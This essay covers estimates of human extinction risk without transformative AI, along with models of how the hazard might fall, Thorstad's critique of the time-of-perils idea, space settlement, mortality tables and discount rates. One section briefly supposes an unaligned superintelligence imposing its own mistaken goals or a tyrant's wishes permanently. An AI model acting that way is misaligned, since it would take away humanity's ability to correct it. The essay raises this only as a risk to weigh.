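Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years. Testing whether events they call 1-in-10,000 chances happen that rarely would take tens of thousands of forecasts. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that five of the 157 people who forecast total extinction risk gave exactly zero. All five were superforecasters, and nobody could justify a probability of zero. When the yearly rates are converted to risk by 2100, the middle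 90% of the other answers range from about 0.001% to 49%.

Because the forecasts vary so widely, the choice of average matters. For nuclear extinction, the median in Grilo's data corresponds to about 0.1% by 2100 and the mean to about 1.6%. The mean gives weight to a worried minority whom the median ignores, and that minority could be right. Natural hazards offer a partial check. The mean forecast for natural extinction, excluding disease, was about 1 in 12,000 a year, above even the most conservative upper bound from humanity's 200,000-year record. The median was about 1 in 1.6 million. A few implausibly high answers evidently distort the mean here, so medians are probably the better guide overall.

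The wording of a question can matter even more. In a survey alongside the tournament, members of the public gave a median 5% chance of extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. Others answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, and their median was 1 in 30 million. An institute staff member thought the wording affected tournament participants less, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But nobody tested the participants for this effect, and even a much weaker one could change a small estimate tenfold.

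Who took part probably raised the experts' forecasts. The organisers recruited some of them through the Effective Altruism Forum and organisations that work on existential risk, and 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually willing to take extinction seriously.

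Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. The superforecasters' advantage on this measure came from predicting one another, which is easier in a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. The lower estimates therefore may not mean that better judges are less worried.

### A plausible range

A reasonable range for the risk of extinction by 2100 without transformative AI is about 0.1% to 3%. The low end is close to the sum of the superforecasters' median estimates for non-AI risks, and the high end comes from subtracting AI risk from the experts' total. The risk could be lower if isolated communities are as hard to wipe out as the evidence on nuclear winter and past epidemics suggests, or higher if a new invention makes mass killing easy or existing AI has already made engineered pathogens much more dangerous than forecasters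 assumed in 2022.

On these figures, humanity is default-alive this century. Doubling the high estimate would still leave a 94% chance of avoiding extinction. Spreading Ord's 8.7% risk evenly over the century gives about 6.5% between now and the end of 2100, and much of that is dystopia or unrecoverable collapse rather than extinction. The superforecasters' medians for global catastrophe from causes other than AI add up to almost 6%, which makes a catastrophe considerably more likely than extinction.

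The highest forecasts depend mainly on pathogens. Experts attributed 1.6 percentage points of risk to named causes other than AI, of which 1.01 came from pathogens. Pathogens are also the largest known threat remaining in Ord's table. Better evidence on whether an engineered disease could reach and kill isolated groups would therefore narrow the range more than further work on asteroids or the climate.

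## Whether survival can last indefinitely

A civilisation that is very likely to reach 2100 may have no chance of lasting indefinitely. Suppose humanity's yearly risk of existential catastrophe is 0.2%, about five times the top of the range for extinction without AI. If that risk never changes, humanity has a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe for about 350 years (ln 2 divided by 0.002) and is certain to suffer one eventually. If the risk instead halves every 50 years, the yearly risks add up to only 0.144 over all time (0.002 × 50/ln 2), and humanity has an 87% chance of never suffering a catastrophe.

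| Path of a hazard that starts at 0.2% a year | To the end of 2100 | 1,000 years | 1 million years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 86% | 14% | effectively zero | zero |
| Half as high after 50 years, a third after 100, a quarter after 150, and so on | 91% | 74% | 37% | zero |
| Halves every 50 years until it reaches 1 in a million, then stays there | 91% | 87% | 32% | zero |
| Halves every 50 years without limit | 91% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

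The three falling hazards give the same chance of reaching 2100, so surviving this century would not show which one humanity faced. They differ in the long run because humanity can survive indefinitely only if cumulative risk is finite. If the hazard falls towards zero too slowly, cumulative risk is still infinite, as in the second row. But a civilisation facing that hazard would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years, several times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. For most purposes, how low the hazard gets and how soon matter more than whether cumulative risk is finite.

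Without AI, the estimated risk of extinction by 2100 is 0.1% to 3%. If that risk continued at the same yearly rate, humanity would have even odds of dying out within about 51,000 years on the low estimate, or 1,700 years on the high one. Calling humanity default-alive in the indefinite sense therefore requires a reason to expect the yearly risk to fall. People who think the risk is high now often appeal to the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk will soon drop to a permanently low level. The idea is usually credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that many planetary civilisations invent the means to destroy themselves, and that some survive by learning to limit the use of those means.

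### Why stopping progress could be fatal

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how the pace of technology affects cumulative risk. In their simplest model, the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology, A, which rises without limit. Each level adds its hazard multiplied by the time humanity spends there:

cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

Here δ(A) is the hazard at level A, and Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances through it. A stage with a hazard of 0.1% a year adds 0.1 to the total if it lasts a century, but only 0.05 if humanity gets through it in 50 years.

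Permanent stagnation at any positive hazard therefore ends in catastrophe, because the exposure never ends. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 state. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs and biological dangers of the past century again. If such shocks kept happening, one of the repeats would presumably end in disaster.

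Faster progress has the opposite effect. If all technology advanced twice as fast, the hazard in the last row of the table would halve every 25 years instead of every 50, and the chance of lasting survival would rise from 87% to 93%. Faster progress would still raise that chance if technology made the world more dangerous before making it safer. People would reach the dangerous stage sooner and might face a higher risk in their own lifetimes, but humanity would spend less time there. If the cumulative risk is infinite, a temporary acceleration makes no difference, though a permanent one can sometimes make the risk finite.

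Even if catastrophe is certain eventually, it may be very far off. A society that stagnated at a hazard of 1 in 10 million a year would last 10 million years on average. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that growth can shorten a civilisation's life expectancy if it leads to a permanently higher hazard. Their first model gives no reason to think that more advanced technology will be safer.

### Growing rich enough to buy safety

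Their second model supplies a reason. Economists have proposed that pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once it is rich enough to care more about clean air than about extra goods, a pattern they call an environmental Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive an "existential risk Kuznets curve" in the same way. Technology A sets the most that people could consume, and a policymaker chooses the share x that they actually consume, giving up the rest for safety:

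C = Ax and δ = δ̄A^α x^β

C is consumption, δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of risk, and α and β measure how strongly the hazard responds to technology and to the share consumed. With x fixed, better technology always raises the hazard. But β is assumed to be larger than α, so a society that held its consumption steady and spent all further growth on safety would become safer. Without that assumption, only a collapse in consumption could prevent catastrophe.

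While people are poor, the policymaker gives up nothing, and the hazard rises with technology. Later, extra consumption is worth less and people have a more valuable future to lose, so safety becomes worth buying. From then on, the policymaker balances the benefit of consuming slightly more against the harm from the added risk:

C^(1−γ) = βδv

Here v is the value of civilisation's future, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, even unlimited consumption would add only a limited amount of wellbeing, so v levels off. The left side keeps shrinking as consumption grows, so the hazard δ must also shrink, fast enough to keep the cumulative risk finite. If γ equals 1, the hazard falls only in inverse proportion to time, as in the second row of the table, and catastrophe is eventually certain. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a positive level. Trammell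 and Aschenbrenner cite evidence that γ is above 1 and use 1.5 in their main example.

In that example, the hazard is 0.1% a year today, peaks around 2050 and then declines, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of lasting survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The example illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner matched today's hazard to an often-cited figure from the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, and chose other values partly to make the curve easy to see.

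Survival in the example also requires enormous sacrifices. In the long run, the share of potential output that people consume halves about every 58 years. Consumption still grows by 0.8% a year, because technology grows faster than the share shrinks, but society would eventually spend nearly everything it could produce on safety. Ord estimates that in 2020 the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the true effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures against smaller disasters. They also note that people made no such effort 300 years ago.

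A world without transformative AI might not grow fast enough for this escape. With the same example values, technology must keep growing faster than the fifth power of elapsed time, which means increasing more than 32-fold each time the elapsed time doubles. In Jones's model of a shrinking population, the stock of ideas never passes a fixed ceiling. Even a stable population would fall short if ideas became harder to find as quickly as in his more pessimistic case, because the stock would then grow only as the cube root of time. Combining the two models is rough, and the hazard might already be tiny by the time growth slowed. But anyone who relies on growth to make humanity safe would need to explain how it could continue for thousands of years without transformative AI.

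### Danger from invention itself

So far the danger has come from having a technology, such as a large nuclear arsenal. It could also come from the act of invention, as in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. If the next 100 major inventions each had a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation, the chance of surviving them all would be about 90%, whether they took a decade or a century. Stopping invention would remove this danger.

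The pace of invention affects the total risk if inventions are more or less dangerous when they arrive closer together. Suppose doubling the pace multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ. The same inventions then take half as long, so the total risk from them is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, the total risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, it doubles, perhaps because people have too little time to learn from one invention before the next. If ζ is below 1, faster invention lowers the total risk.

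Good policy can make faster progress safe in more cases. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, once society is paying for safety, an acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ−1), which is 5 with the values above. One reason is that some precautions cover many risks at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases costs the same however many laboratories are doing dangerous work, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula overemphasises precautions that cover many risks, and conclude only that the effect of speed on this type of risk is ambiguous.

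They also give a counterexample in which faster progress is fatal even though the danger comes from having technologies. Suppose that institutions and safety measures improve at a pace nobody can accelerate and reduce the hazard in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², while technology increases it in proportion to (1 + t)^k. The hazard is then (1 + t)^(k−2). With k = 0.5, the cumulative risk is 2, and the chance of lasting survival is 14%. With faster progress, at k = 1.5, technology offsets so much of the institutions' improvement that the cumulative risk is infinite and humanity has no chance of lasting survival.

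Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach their more hopeful results by assuming that a policymaker balances safety against consumption optimally, but they cite work arguing that actual policy falls far short of this. They add that their argument is not a case against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is a large part of what makes the richer society safer. Their results concern the pace of all technology together, so they do not show that refusing to build superintelligence would be dangerous. A moratorium would hold back one technology while vaccines and other defences kept improving. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that such a selective policy may do more for safety than changing the pace of all research.

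### Thorstad's argument

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, examines what the path of the hazard means for the value of preventing catastrophe. Many people who think that existential risk is high this century also think that reducing it is astronomically important, because so many future lives are at stake. Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second. He begins with a simple model that Ord developed, which has four premises:

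1. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v.
2. Each century carries the same risk of catastrophe, r.
3. Every catastrophe is extinction, so nothing of value comes after it.
4. People today can reduce the risk only in their own century.

Let F be the expected value of the future once humanity is sure to survive the present century, counting that century. It consists of v now and a 1 − r chance of being in the same position next century, so F = v + (1 − r)F, which gives F = v/r. At present humanity has only a 1 − r chance of getting through the century, so its prospects are worth (1 − r)v/r. The gain from removing all of this century's risk is therefore

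v/r − (1 − r)v/r = v

If the risk is the same every century, eliminating it for this century alone adds one century of value, v, however high the risk is. At 20% a century, the expected value of humanity's future rises from 4v to 5v, and at 0.1% it rises from 999v to 1,000v. When the risk is higher, eliminating it this century prevents a more likely catastrophe, but the future it protects is worth less because later centuries are also riskier. The two effects cancel exactly.

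Relaxing the first premise raises the value of reducing risk mainly when the risk is low. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, then cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v at a risk of 20% a century, but 50v at 0.2%. Relaxing the fourth premise also makes little difference when the risk is high. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only about 0.56v.

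The second premise makes the greatest difference. *High risk, low reward*, the later version of Thorstad's paper, calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% a century during a time of perils and much lower afterwards.

| Length of the time of perils | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
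| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3.0v |

The stakes of surviving the present perils are high only if the perils are short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, but will have a long life if they survive it, with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time left.

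Lasting longer requires a lower later risk. Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) considers Bostrom's scenario of a billion people living on Earth for a billion years. To have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need a constant risk below about 2 in a million per century. For a 50% chance, the risk would have to be about 1 in 14 million per century.

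### Whether growth or wisdom could end the danger

Thorstad examines three arguments for the time of perils hypothesis that do not rely on AI: economic growth, wisdom and space settlement. In 2022 he called the hypothesis "probably false", and in the later version of his paper he calls the arguments for it inconclusive.

Thorstad's criticism of the growth argument addresses an earlier model by Aschenbrenner, in which consumption drives the risk. Thorstad objects that the most serious dangers, such as engineered pathogens, come from technology. The newer model meets this objection by making the hazard depend directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it withstands his critique. Thorstad also observes that safety technology can be dangerous, since a system that could deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also direct one towards it. The newer model omits this problem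 because it assumes that spending on safety always lowers the hazard.

His most serious objection, which applies to both models, is that safety benefits the whole world, so each country has a reason to let others pay for it. Politicians who face an election within a few years also have little reason to protect people centuries from now. The growth argument shows that a rich world could afford to be safe and would have good reason to be, but not that about 200 separate governments would act on that reason.

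Sagan and Ord hope instead that humanity will grow wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may still acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce risk so much. He reasons that if the government of a country with 5% of the world's population came to care about all of humanity, it would give survival at most 20 times as much weight as before. For India and China, which each hold more than 15%, the factor would be less than seven. Pessimists need risk to fall by a much larger factor than either of these.

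This calculation leaves out the fact that a united world would have no rival states to fight a nuclear war, regardless of how much weight its government gave to future people. But Thorstad is right that nobody has described how such unity would come about within a few centuries or what would make it last.

### Space settlement as protection

If people lived on many worlds, humanity might survive a disaster that destroyed any one world. Thorstad grants that this would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but the natural risk is already very low. He doubts that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from an attacker who could infect everyone on Earth, since the attacker could also send the pathogen to Mars. Settlements around other stars would be better protected, because nothing can reach them faster than light and they might have years of warning. He expects it to take many millennia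 to establish them.

His simple model, however, gives humanity the same risk however widely it spreads. Suppose that each settlement has a constant 10% chance of dying out in any century and founds one new settlement in each century that it survives. If their fates are independent, the chance q that the whole family of settlements eventually dies out satisfies

q = 0.1 + 0.9q²

The first term is the chance that the original settlement fails at once. The second is the chance that it survives and founds another, but both lines later die out. The correct solution is the smaller one, q = 1/9. Humanity would therefore have an 89% chance of lasting for as long as the settlements could keep multiplying, even though no single settlement ever became safer. Nearly all the danger comes in the first century, before there is a second settlement.

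The same reasoning suggested that scattered survivors of a collapse would be unlikely to all die out, and it has the same weakness here. If a common cause had a 0.1% chance each century of destroying every settlement, humanity would last at most 1,000 centuries on average, however many worlds it had settled. Such a cause might be war, a hostile AI or a slow-acting disease carried by travellers. Settlements that isolated themselves completely to avoid infection or attack could outlast the rest, and war across the distances between worlds might be too difficult to be worth fighting.

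In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Matthew Rendall (2024) suspects that humanity will not last in the long run without "a real game-changer", and defends space settlement against Thorstad's criticisms. After a detailed appraisal in *Security Among The Stars*, Chris concludes that settlement could add significantly to humanity's security at a manageable cost, if done well. But in *Dark Skies* (discussed in The Space Review), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that rivalry between worlds would make settlement a threat comparable to nuclear war, and that people should wait at least several centuries before trying it.

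A space settlement protects humanity only if it can survive without supplies from Earth. Nobody has built one, and doing so is the main difficulty for a world without transformative AI. Until then, islands and other isolated communities on Earth provide the same kind of protection against many of the same dangers. Settlement is nonetheless the clearest way to reduce the risk to humanity without a world government or great wisdom. It could take thousands of years and still succeed if the risk in the meantime is as low as the estimates for extinction without AI suggest, but probably not if the risk is 20% a century.

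### How much confidence lasting safety needs

Thorstad's critics reply that the time of perils hypothesis can matter even if it is unlikely. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high on average. Suppose someone thinks there is a 99% chance that the risk will stay at 20% a century and a 1% chance that it will drop to 0.01% after two centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v in the first case and 160v in the second. The weighted average is about 1.7v, and 94% of it comes from the second case.

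Thorstad has conceded that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils would make reducing risk astronomically valuable on many assumptions. But Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, denies that such a claim deserves a 1% probability unless someone argues for it in detail. The version that supports the highest values combines four claims: the risk is now 10 to 20% a century, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall ten-thousandfold or more, and it will stay low without exception for perhaps a billion years. He argues that this story competes with countless other detailed stories about the future, most of which must have tiny probabilities because they cannot all be true. More broadly, he tries to "shed zeroes" from the value of reducing existential risk by raising several objections that each lower it by some factor, then asking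 whether it is still astronomical.

Yetter-Chappell is right about how averages work, and Thorstad is right that the probability needs support. But they disagree about how valuable it is to reduce risk, which is a different question from whether humanity will probably last. In the example above, humanity would have a 64% chance of getting through two perilous centuries. If we were only 1% confident that it would be safe afterwards, its chance of a very long future would be about 0.6%. That chance might justify large efforts to prevent catastrophe, but it would not make humanity default-alive in the indefinite sense.

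Survival in the indefinite sense also requires less than Thorstad's four claims. The risk need not be high now, and if it starts low, it can fall slowly. If the risk is 3% this century and the hazard halves every century, the cumulative risk over all time is about 6%, even though the hazard would take about 1,000 years to fall a thousandfold. If the risk starts at 20% and the hazard falls at the same speed, the chance of lasting survival is 64%. People who accept the lower estimates therefore need to assume only that the risk will keep falling steadily forever, which is still a strong assumption.

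Uncertainty about the hazard also raises the estimated chance of long-term survival. Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, points out that the Stern Review's extinction rate of 0.1% a year would leave humanity less than 1 chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that rate is at least ten times too high, and a tenth of it would give a 37% chance. Someone who found the two rates equally credible should put the chance at about 18%, nearly all of it from the lower rate. Similarly, the chance of lasting indefinitely depends on how much confidence one has in paths with a finite cumulative risk, however bad the other paths are. Rendall's subjective estimate is a 5 or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

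A long future could also have great value without lasting for ever. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that a spacefaring civilisation certain to destroy itself after 10,000 years might first support vast numbers of happy minds, many of them digital. This argument depends heavily on advanced technology. A world without transformative AI might have no digital minds, and its population might be shrinking.

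### AI as the way out and as a peril

Rendall and Bentham's Bulldog both include advanced AI among the things that could secure humanity's survival. *High risk, low reward* sets that possibility aside because it raises too many separate questions. A superintelligent system, or a single authority controlling one, might detect every attempt to build a weapon of mass destruction and enforce a ban on such weapons for as long as it lasted. The system would not age or lose elections, so it could provide a permanence that human institutions have never achieved. It might also speed up space settlement and keep science advancing after the human population had shrunk.

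Rendall adds that AI may threaten humanity only once, whereas a nuclear arsenal is dangerous every year it exists. If superintelligence is impossible, or if humanity survives its arrival, much of the danger from AI may be over. Treating it as a risk that recurs every century would then greatly overstate the long-run danger. But he accepts that some risk could persist unless a benign system gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors. Otherwise, rival systems might threaten one another and humanity indefinitely.

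One objection is that AI may itself be the largest risk. Ord estimates a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over a century, compared with 8.7% for all the other risks in his table combined. A system powerful enough to prevent every other catastrophe could also make a bad outcome permanent. If it enforced a tyrant's wishes or its own mistaken goals, humanity would avoid extinction but still suffer an existential catastrophe.

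Whether AI improves humanity's long-run chances therefore depends on what those chances are without it. If p is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe and s is the chance of lasting safety for a humanity that survives its arrival, building AI helps only if (1 − p)s exceeds the chance of lasting safety without it. If p is 10%, s must be above about 22% when the chance without AI is 20%, and above about 67% when it is 60%. People who doubt that growth, wisdom and space settlement would keep humanity safe without AI will find it easier to accept the risk of building it.

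Humanity could also delay AI, an option this comparison leaves out by treating the choice as now or never. At the high end of the range for extinction without AI, a 50-year delay would carry about a 2% risk of extinction. If AI would bring the same chance of lasting safety whenever it arrived, the delay would improve humanity's long-run chances as long as it reduced the risk from AI from 10% to below about 8%. If the risk from everything else were Ord's 8.7% a century, the risk from AI would have to fall below about 6%. Neither figure includes the billions of people who would die of ordinary causes during those 50 years.

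## How long individuals can expect to live, and how they weigh the future

More than half of the people now alive will be dead in 50 years, even if humanity survives for a million years. Someone who expects to die within a few decades has a selfish reason to care less about what happens afterwards, and economists have calculated how much less. Their calculation is a poor guide to how a society should treat its future, and surveys and experiments suggest that it is also a poor guide to how most people feel about posterity.

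### What life tables show

A life table shows how many of an imaginary group of 100,000 newborns would be alive at each age if they faced a single year's death rates throughout their lives. The table below is based on *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026). Each chance of survival is the number alive at the later age divided by the number alive at the earlier one.

| Age now | Average years left | Chance of dying within a year | Alive in 10 years | Alive in 30 years | Alive in 50 years |
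|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59.7 | 0.07% | 99% | 95% | 79% |
| 50 | 32.0 | 0.39% | 94% | 63% | 2% |
| 80 | 9.4 | 4.6% | 44% | effectively zero | effectively zero |

The yearly chance of dying is lowest at age 10, at about 1 in 10,000. It doubles roughly every eight years between ages 50 and 90, reaching 13.8% at 90. The British actuary Benjamin Gompertz described this exponential rise in 1825. Because of it, a constant yearly risk is a poor model of human mortality.

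Life expectancy also differs widely between groups. At 20, American women can expect 62.1 more years and men 57.4. Life expectancy at birth ranges from 71.1 years for American Indians and Alaska Natives to 85.8 for Asian Americans. For the whole country it is 79.0 years, compared with 73.3 for the world in 2024, according to Onmanorama's *World population to peak by 2080s* (2024). All these figures assume that death rates stay at their 2024 levels, so people will live longer than the figures suggest if medicine keeps improving.

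For most adults, the risk of dying in a human extinction is much smaller than the risk of dying from ordinary causes. The range of 0.1% to 3% for extinction by 2100 without transformative AI is equivalent to about 0.001% to 0.04% a year. Even the top of that range is only a tenth of a 50-year-old American's annual risk of dying from ordinary causes, and less than a hundredth of an 80-year-old's. But it is more than half of a 20-year-old's risk and about four times a 10-year-old's.

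### How many people alive today will still be here

Combining a life table with the ages of the world's population shows how quickly the people now alive will die. *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* (Visic) lists UN projections of the number of people in each five-year age group in July 2026. Applying the 2024 American death rates to each group gives the following totals.

| Year | Share of today's people who have died | Number |
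|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 7% | 0.6 billion |
| 2056 | 27% | 2.2 billion |
| 2076 | 53% | 4.4 billion |
| 2100 | 85% | 7.0 billion |

American death rates are lower than the world's present average, but the world should gradually catch up. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2019, Volume II* (2019) projects a global life expectancy of 76.8 years by the late 2040s and 81.7 by the end of the century. Its projections also provide a check on the method. The UN expects 6.34 billion people to be aged 25 or over in 2050. They will be the survivors of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive in 2025, which implies that about 23% of the 2025 population will have died by 2050. American death rates give 21%.

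Much higher figures circulate in online debates about AI. In one set, which ChatGPT generated, 49% of people alive today die within 30 years and 86% within 50. The 30-year figure cannot be right. Half of humanity is younger than 31 and will be under 62 in 2056, so nearly everyone now older than 31 would have to die by then. Overstating the death rate also overstates how many people would die during any delay in life-saving technology.

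Annual deaths will rise even as people live longer, because populations are ageing. In the UN's 2019 projections, they increase from about 57 million in the late 2010s to 90 million in the late 2040s. By the late 2050s, according to Onmanorama, more than half of all deaths will be of people aged 80 or older, up from 17% in 1995.

At these rates, about 15% of people alive today would live to 2100, and nearly all of them are now under 25. Default-alive, in the sense of surviving this century, therefore covers roughly the longest future that anyone alive today can expect to live.

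### Whether medicine could lengthen the horizon

Researchers have extended the lives of mice, but nobody has yet shown that a treatment slows ageing as a whole in people. In 2025 Gkioni and colleagues reported that mice given two existing drugs, rapamycin and trametinib, lived about 30% longer than usual. In the PEARL trial, also published in 2025, healthy adults took rapamycin or a placebo for 48 weeks. The drug had no significant effect on abdominal fat, the trial's main measure, though women on the higher dose gained muscle. In January 2026 US regulators allowed the company Life Biosciences to begin the first human trial of partial reprogramming, a gene therapy meant to return old cells to a younger state. The trial will treat damaged optic nerves, so it can reveal little about lifespan. Demographers expect no great change from present trends. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025)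 studied 23 rich countries and forecast that no generation born between 1939 and 2000 would live to 100 on average. Progress is hard partly because mortality doubles with about every eight years of age, as Gompertz's pattern describes, so even a treatment that halved the death rate at every age past 50 would give people only about eight more years.

### Four reasons to give the future less weight

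A discount rate is how quickly the weight given to a benefit falls with each year of delay. At a constant rate r, a benefit t years away has a weight of e^(−rt). Economists discount for several reasons, and each applies to different people and goods.

One is the chance of not being there. In *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965), the economist Menahem Yaari worked out how a person with an uncertain lifespan should plan their spending. Such a person values a plan at

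∫ S(t) e^(−ρt) u(c(t)) dt

Here c(t) is what they consume at time t, u is the wellbeing they get from it, S(t) is the chance that they are still alive, and ρ is their pure time preference. If their hazard rate is h, S(t) shrinks at that rate, so they discount the future at ρ + h. A person with no pure time preference and a hazard rate of 2.5% a year would still discount the future by 2.5% a year.

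Yaari also showed that people can partly escape this reason for spending early by buying an annuity, which pays more than ordinary savings while they live and nothing after they die. If the annuity is fairly priced, the extra return equals h and exactly offsets the risk of dying, so mortality no longer affects how they spread spending over their lifetime. He also allowed for people who want to leave money to others. The chance of dying does not reduce the value of a bequest, since the heirs receive it after the owner's death.

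Pure time preference is harder to defend. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. On his view, a year of pain in 2126 is as bad as the same pain today. The date matters only if it affects something else, such as the chance that the pain will occur. Yet in a talk three years earlier, Ramsey had said that the eventual cooling of the world did not trouble him, because "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing".

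Defenders of pure time preference reply that without it, the present generation might owe almost unlimited sacrifices to the many people who could come later. This is a real difficulty, but discounting is an odd solution. People can hold that parents may favour their own children over strangers without concluding that the strangers' suffering is less bad. Similarly, the present generation might be entitled to favour itself to some degree without discounting later people's interests by a fixed percentage each year.

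Future people may also be richer. An extra $100 usually does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so economists give it less weight if the recipient will be rich. The formula now known as the Ramsey rule adds this effect to pure time preference:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and δ covers pure time preference and any risk that nobody will be there to benefit. With η = 1, money that goes to someone three times as rich counts for a third as much. This is a reason to discount money, not lives or wellbeing, and it depends on growth continuing. If a shrinking population ended growth, growth would no longer add to the discount. If a collapse made people poorer, an extra sack of grain would be worth more to them than to us.

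Present bias is an extra preference for whatever is immediate. A person with this bias might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30, although the extra wait is one day in both cases. The economist David Laibson (1997) modelled this by multiplying the value of everything after the present by a factor β below 1. If β is 0.7, a benefit next year and one next century each lose 30% of their value, in addition to any ordinary discounting. Present bias therefore gives people no reason to favour 2100 over 2200. Its main effect is to make people delay. They may sincerely plan to start preparing for a pandemic next year, and then make the same plan again when next year arrives.

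### Why a society should not discount for its members' deaths

Selfish people discount future benefits partly because they may die before receiving them, whereas a society's future benefits go to whoever is alive at the time. Suppose a city is considering a flood barrier that would protect a million people in 2126. Almost none of the city's current residents will be among them, but births and migration will keep the city populated unless something destroys it. The planners should reduce the expected benefit by the chance that nobody will be there to protect, which is roughly the chance that the city or humanity will have ended by then.

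Following this reasoning, the Stern Review (2006) rejected pure time preference and set δ at 0.1% a year to allow for extinction. With growth of about 1.3% and η = 1, its overall discount rate was about 1.4%. The economist William Nordhaus (2007) preferred a δ of 1.5%, mainly because he thought discount rates should match the returns people demand on their savings. The table compares these values of δ with two hazard rates, leaving growth out.

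| Yearly rate | What it represents | Weight after 50 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | High end of the range for extinction without AI | 98% | 96% | 82% |
| 0.1% | Stern's allowance for extinction | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 1.5% | Nordhaus's δ | 47% | 22% | 0.06% |
| 2.5% | Mortality of an average living person | 29% | 8% | 0.0004% |

The planners would count about 905,000 of the million people at Stern's rate, but only 82,000 if they mistakenly used a personal hazard of 2.5%. Economists have made this mistake. David Pearce and David Ulph (1995), for example, used the average British death rate, about 1.1% a year, when they estimated a discount rate for the United Kingdom. If the planners used that rate alone, they would count only a third of the people the flood barrier protects.

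Bostrom also separates mortality from pure time preference in his work on the timing of superintelligence, to avoid counting the risk of death twice. But he takes a person-affecting view, on which individual mortality matters to the value of the future. If only people who already exist count, the flood barrier's benefits in 2076 count only for the 47% of them who are still alive, and its benefits in 2126 count for almost nobody. The weight of the future then follows the survival curve of today's population. This weighting comes from restricting whose interests count, not from impatience. Someone who accepts the restriction can still agree with Ramsey that a benefit to a living person matters equally whenever it comes.

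A society that applies the restriction repeatedly can come to regret its earlier choices. Today's residents would refuse to pay for a barrier that helps only people in 2126. By 2100, most residents would be people who do not exist today, and they would wish their predecessors had built it. They would count under the restriction once they were born. An impersonal view avoids this change of mind because it counts people both before and after their births.

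A government that discounts a project's future benefits for the risk of extinction should also account for other events that would make the project useless. The city might decline for economic reasons, or a cheaper technology might replace the barrier. Such risks can easily exceed 0.1% a year, but they vary by project. They are a poor reason to discount the survival of humanity, because it would be valuable in almost any future.

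### Whether people with less time left are less patient

If people discounted the future only for their risk of dying, 20-year-old Americans would discount it by 0.07% a year and 80-year-olds by 4.6%. In experiments, people of all ages often behave as if their discount rates were 20% a year or more, so mortality can explain only a small part of their impatience.

Studies of how patience varies with age have produced different results. Daniel Read and N. L. Read (2004) asked 123 people aged 19 to 89 to choose between earlier and later benefits. Older people discounted the future most, as Yaari's theory suggests, but middle-aged people discounted it less than the young, even though the young have a lower risk of death. Falk and colleagues (2018) also found the greatest patience in middle age in their Global Preferences Survey of about 80,000 people in 76 countries. Seaman and colleagues (2022)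 combined 37 studies with more than 100,000 participants and found a correlation between age and discounting of −0.07, too small to distinguish from zero.

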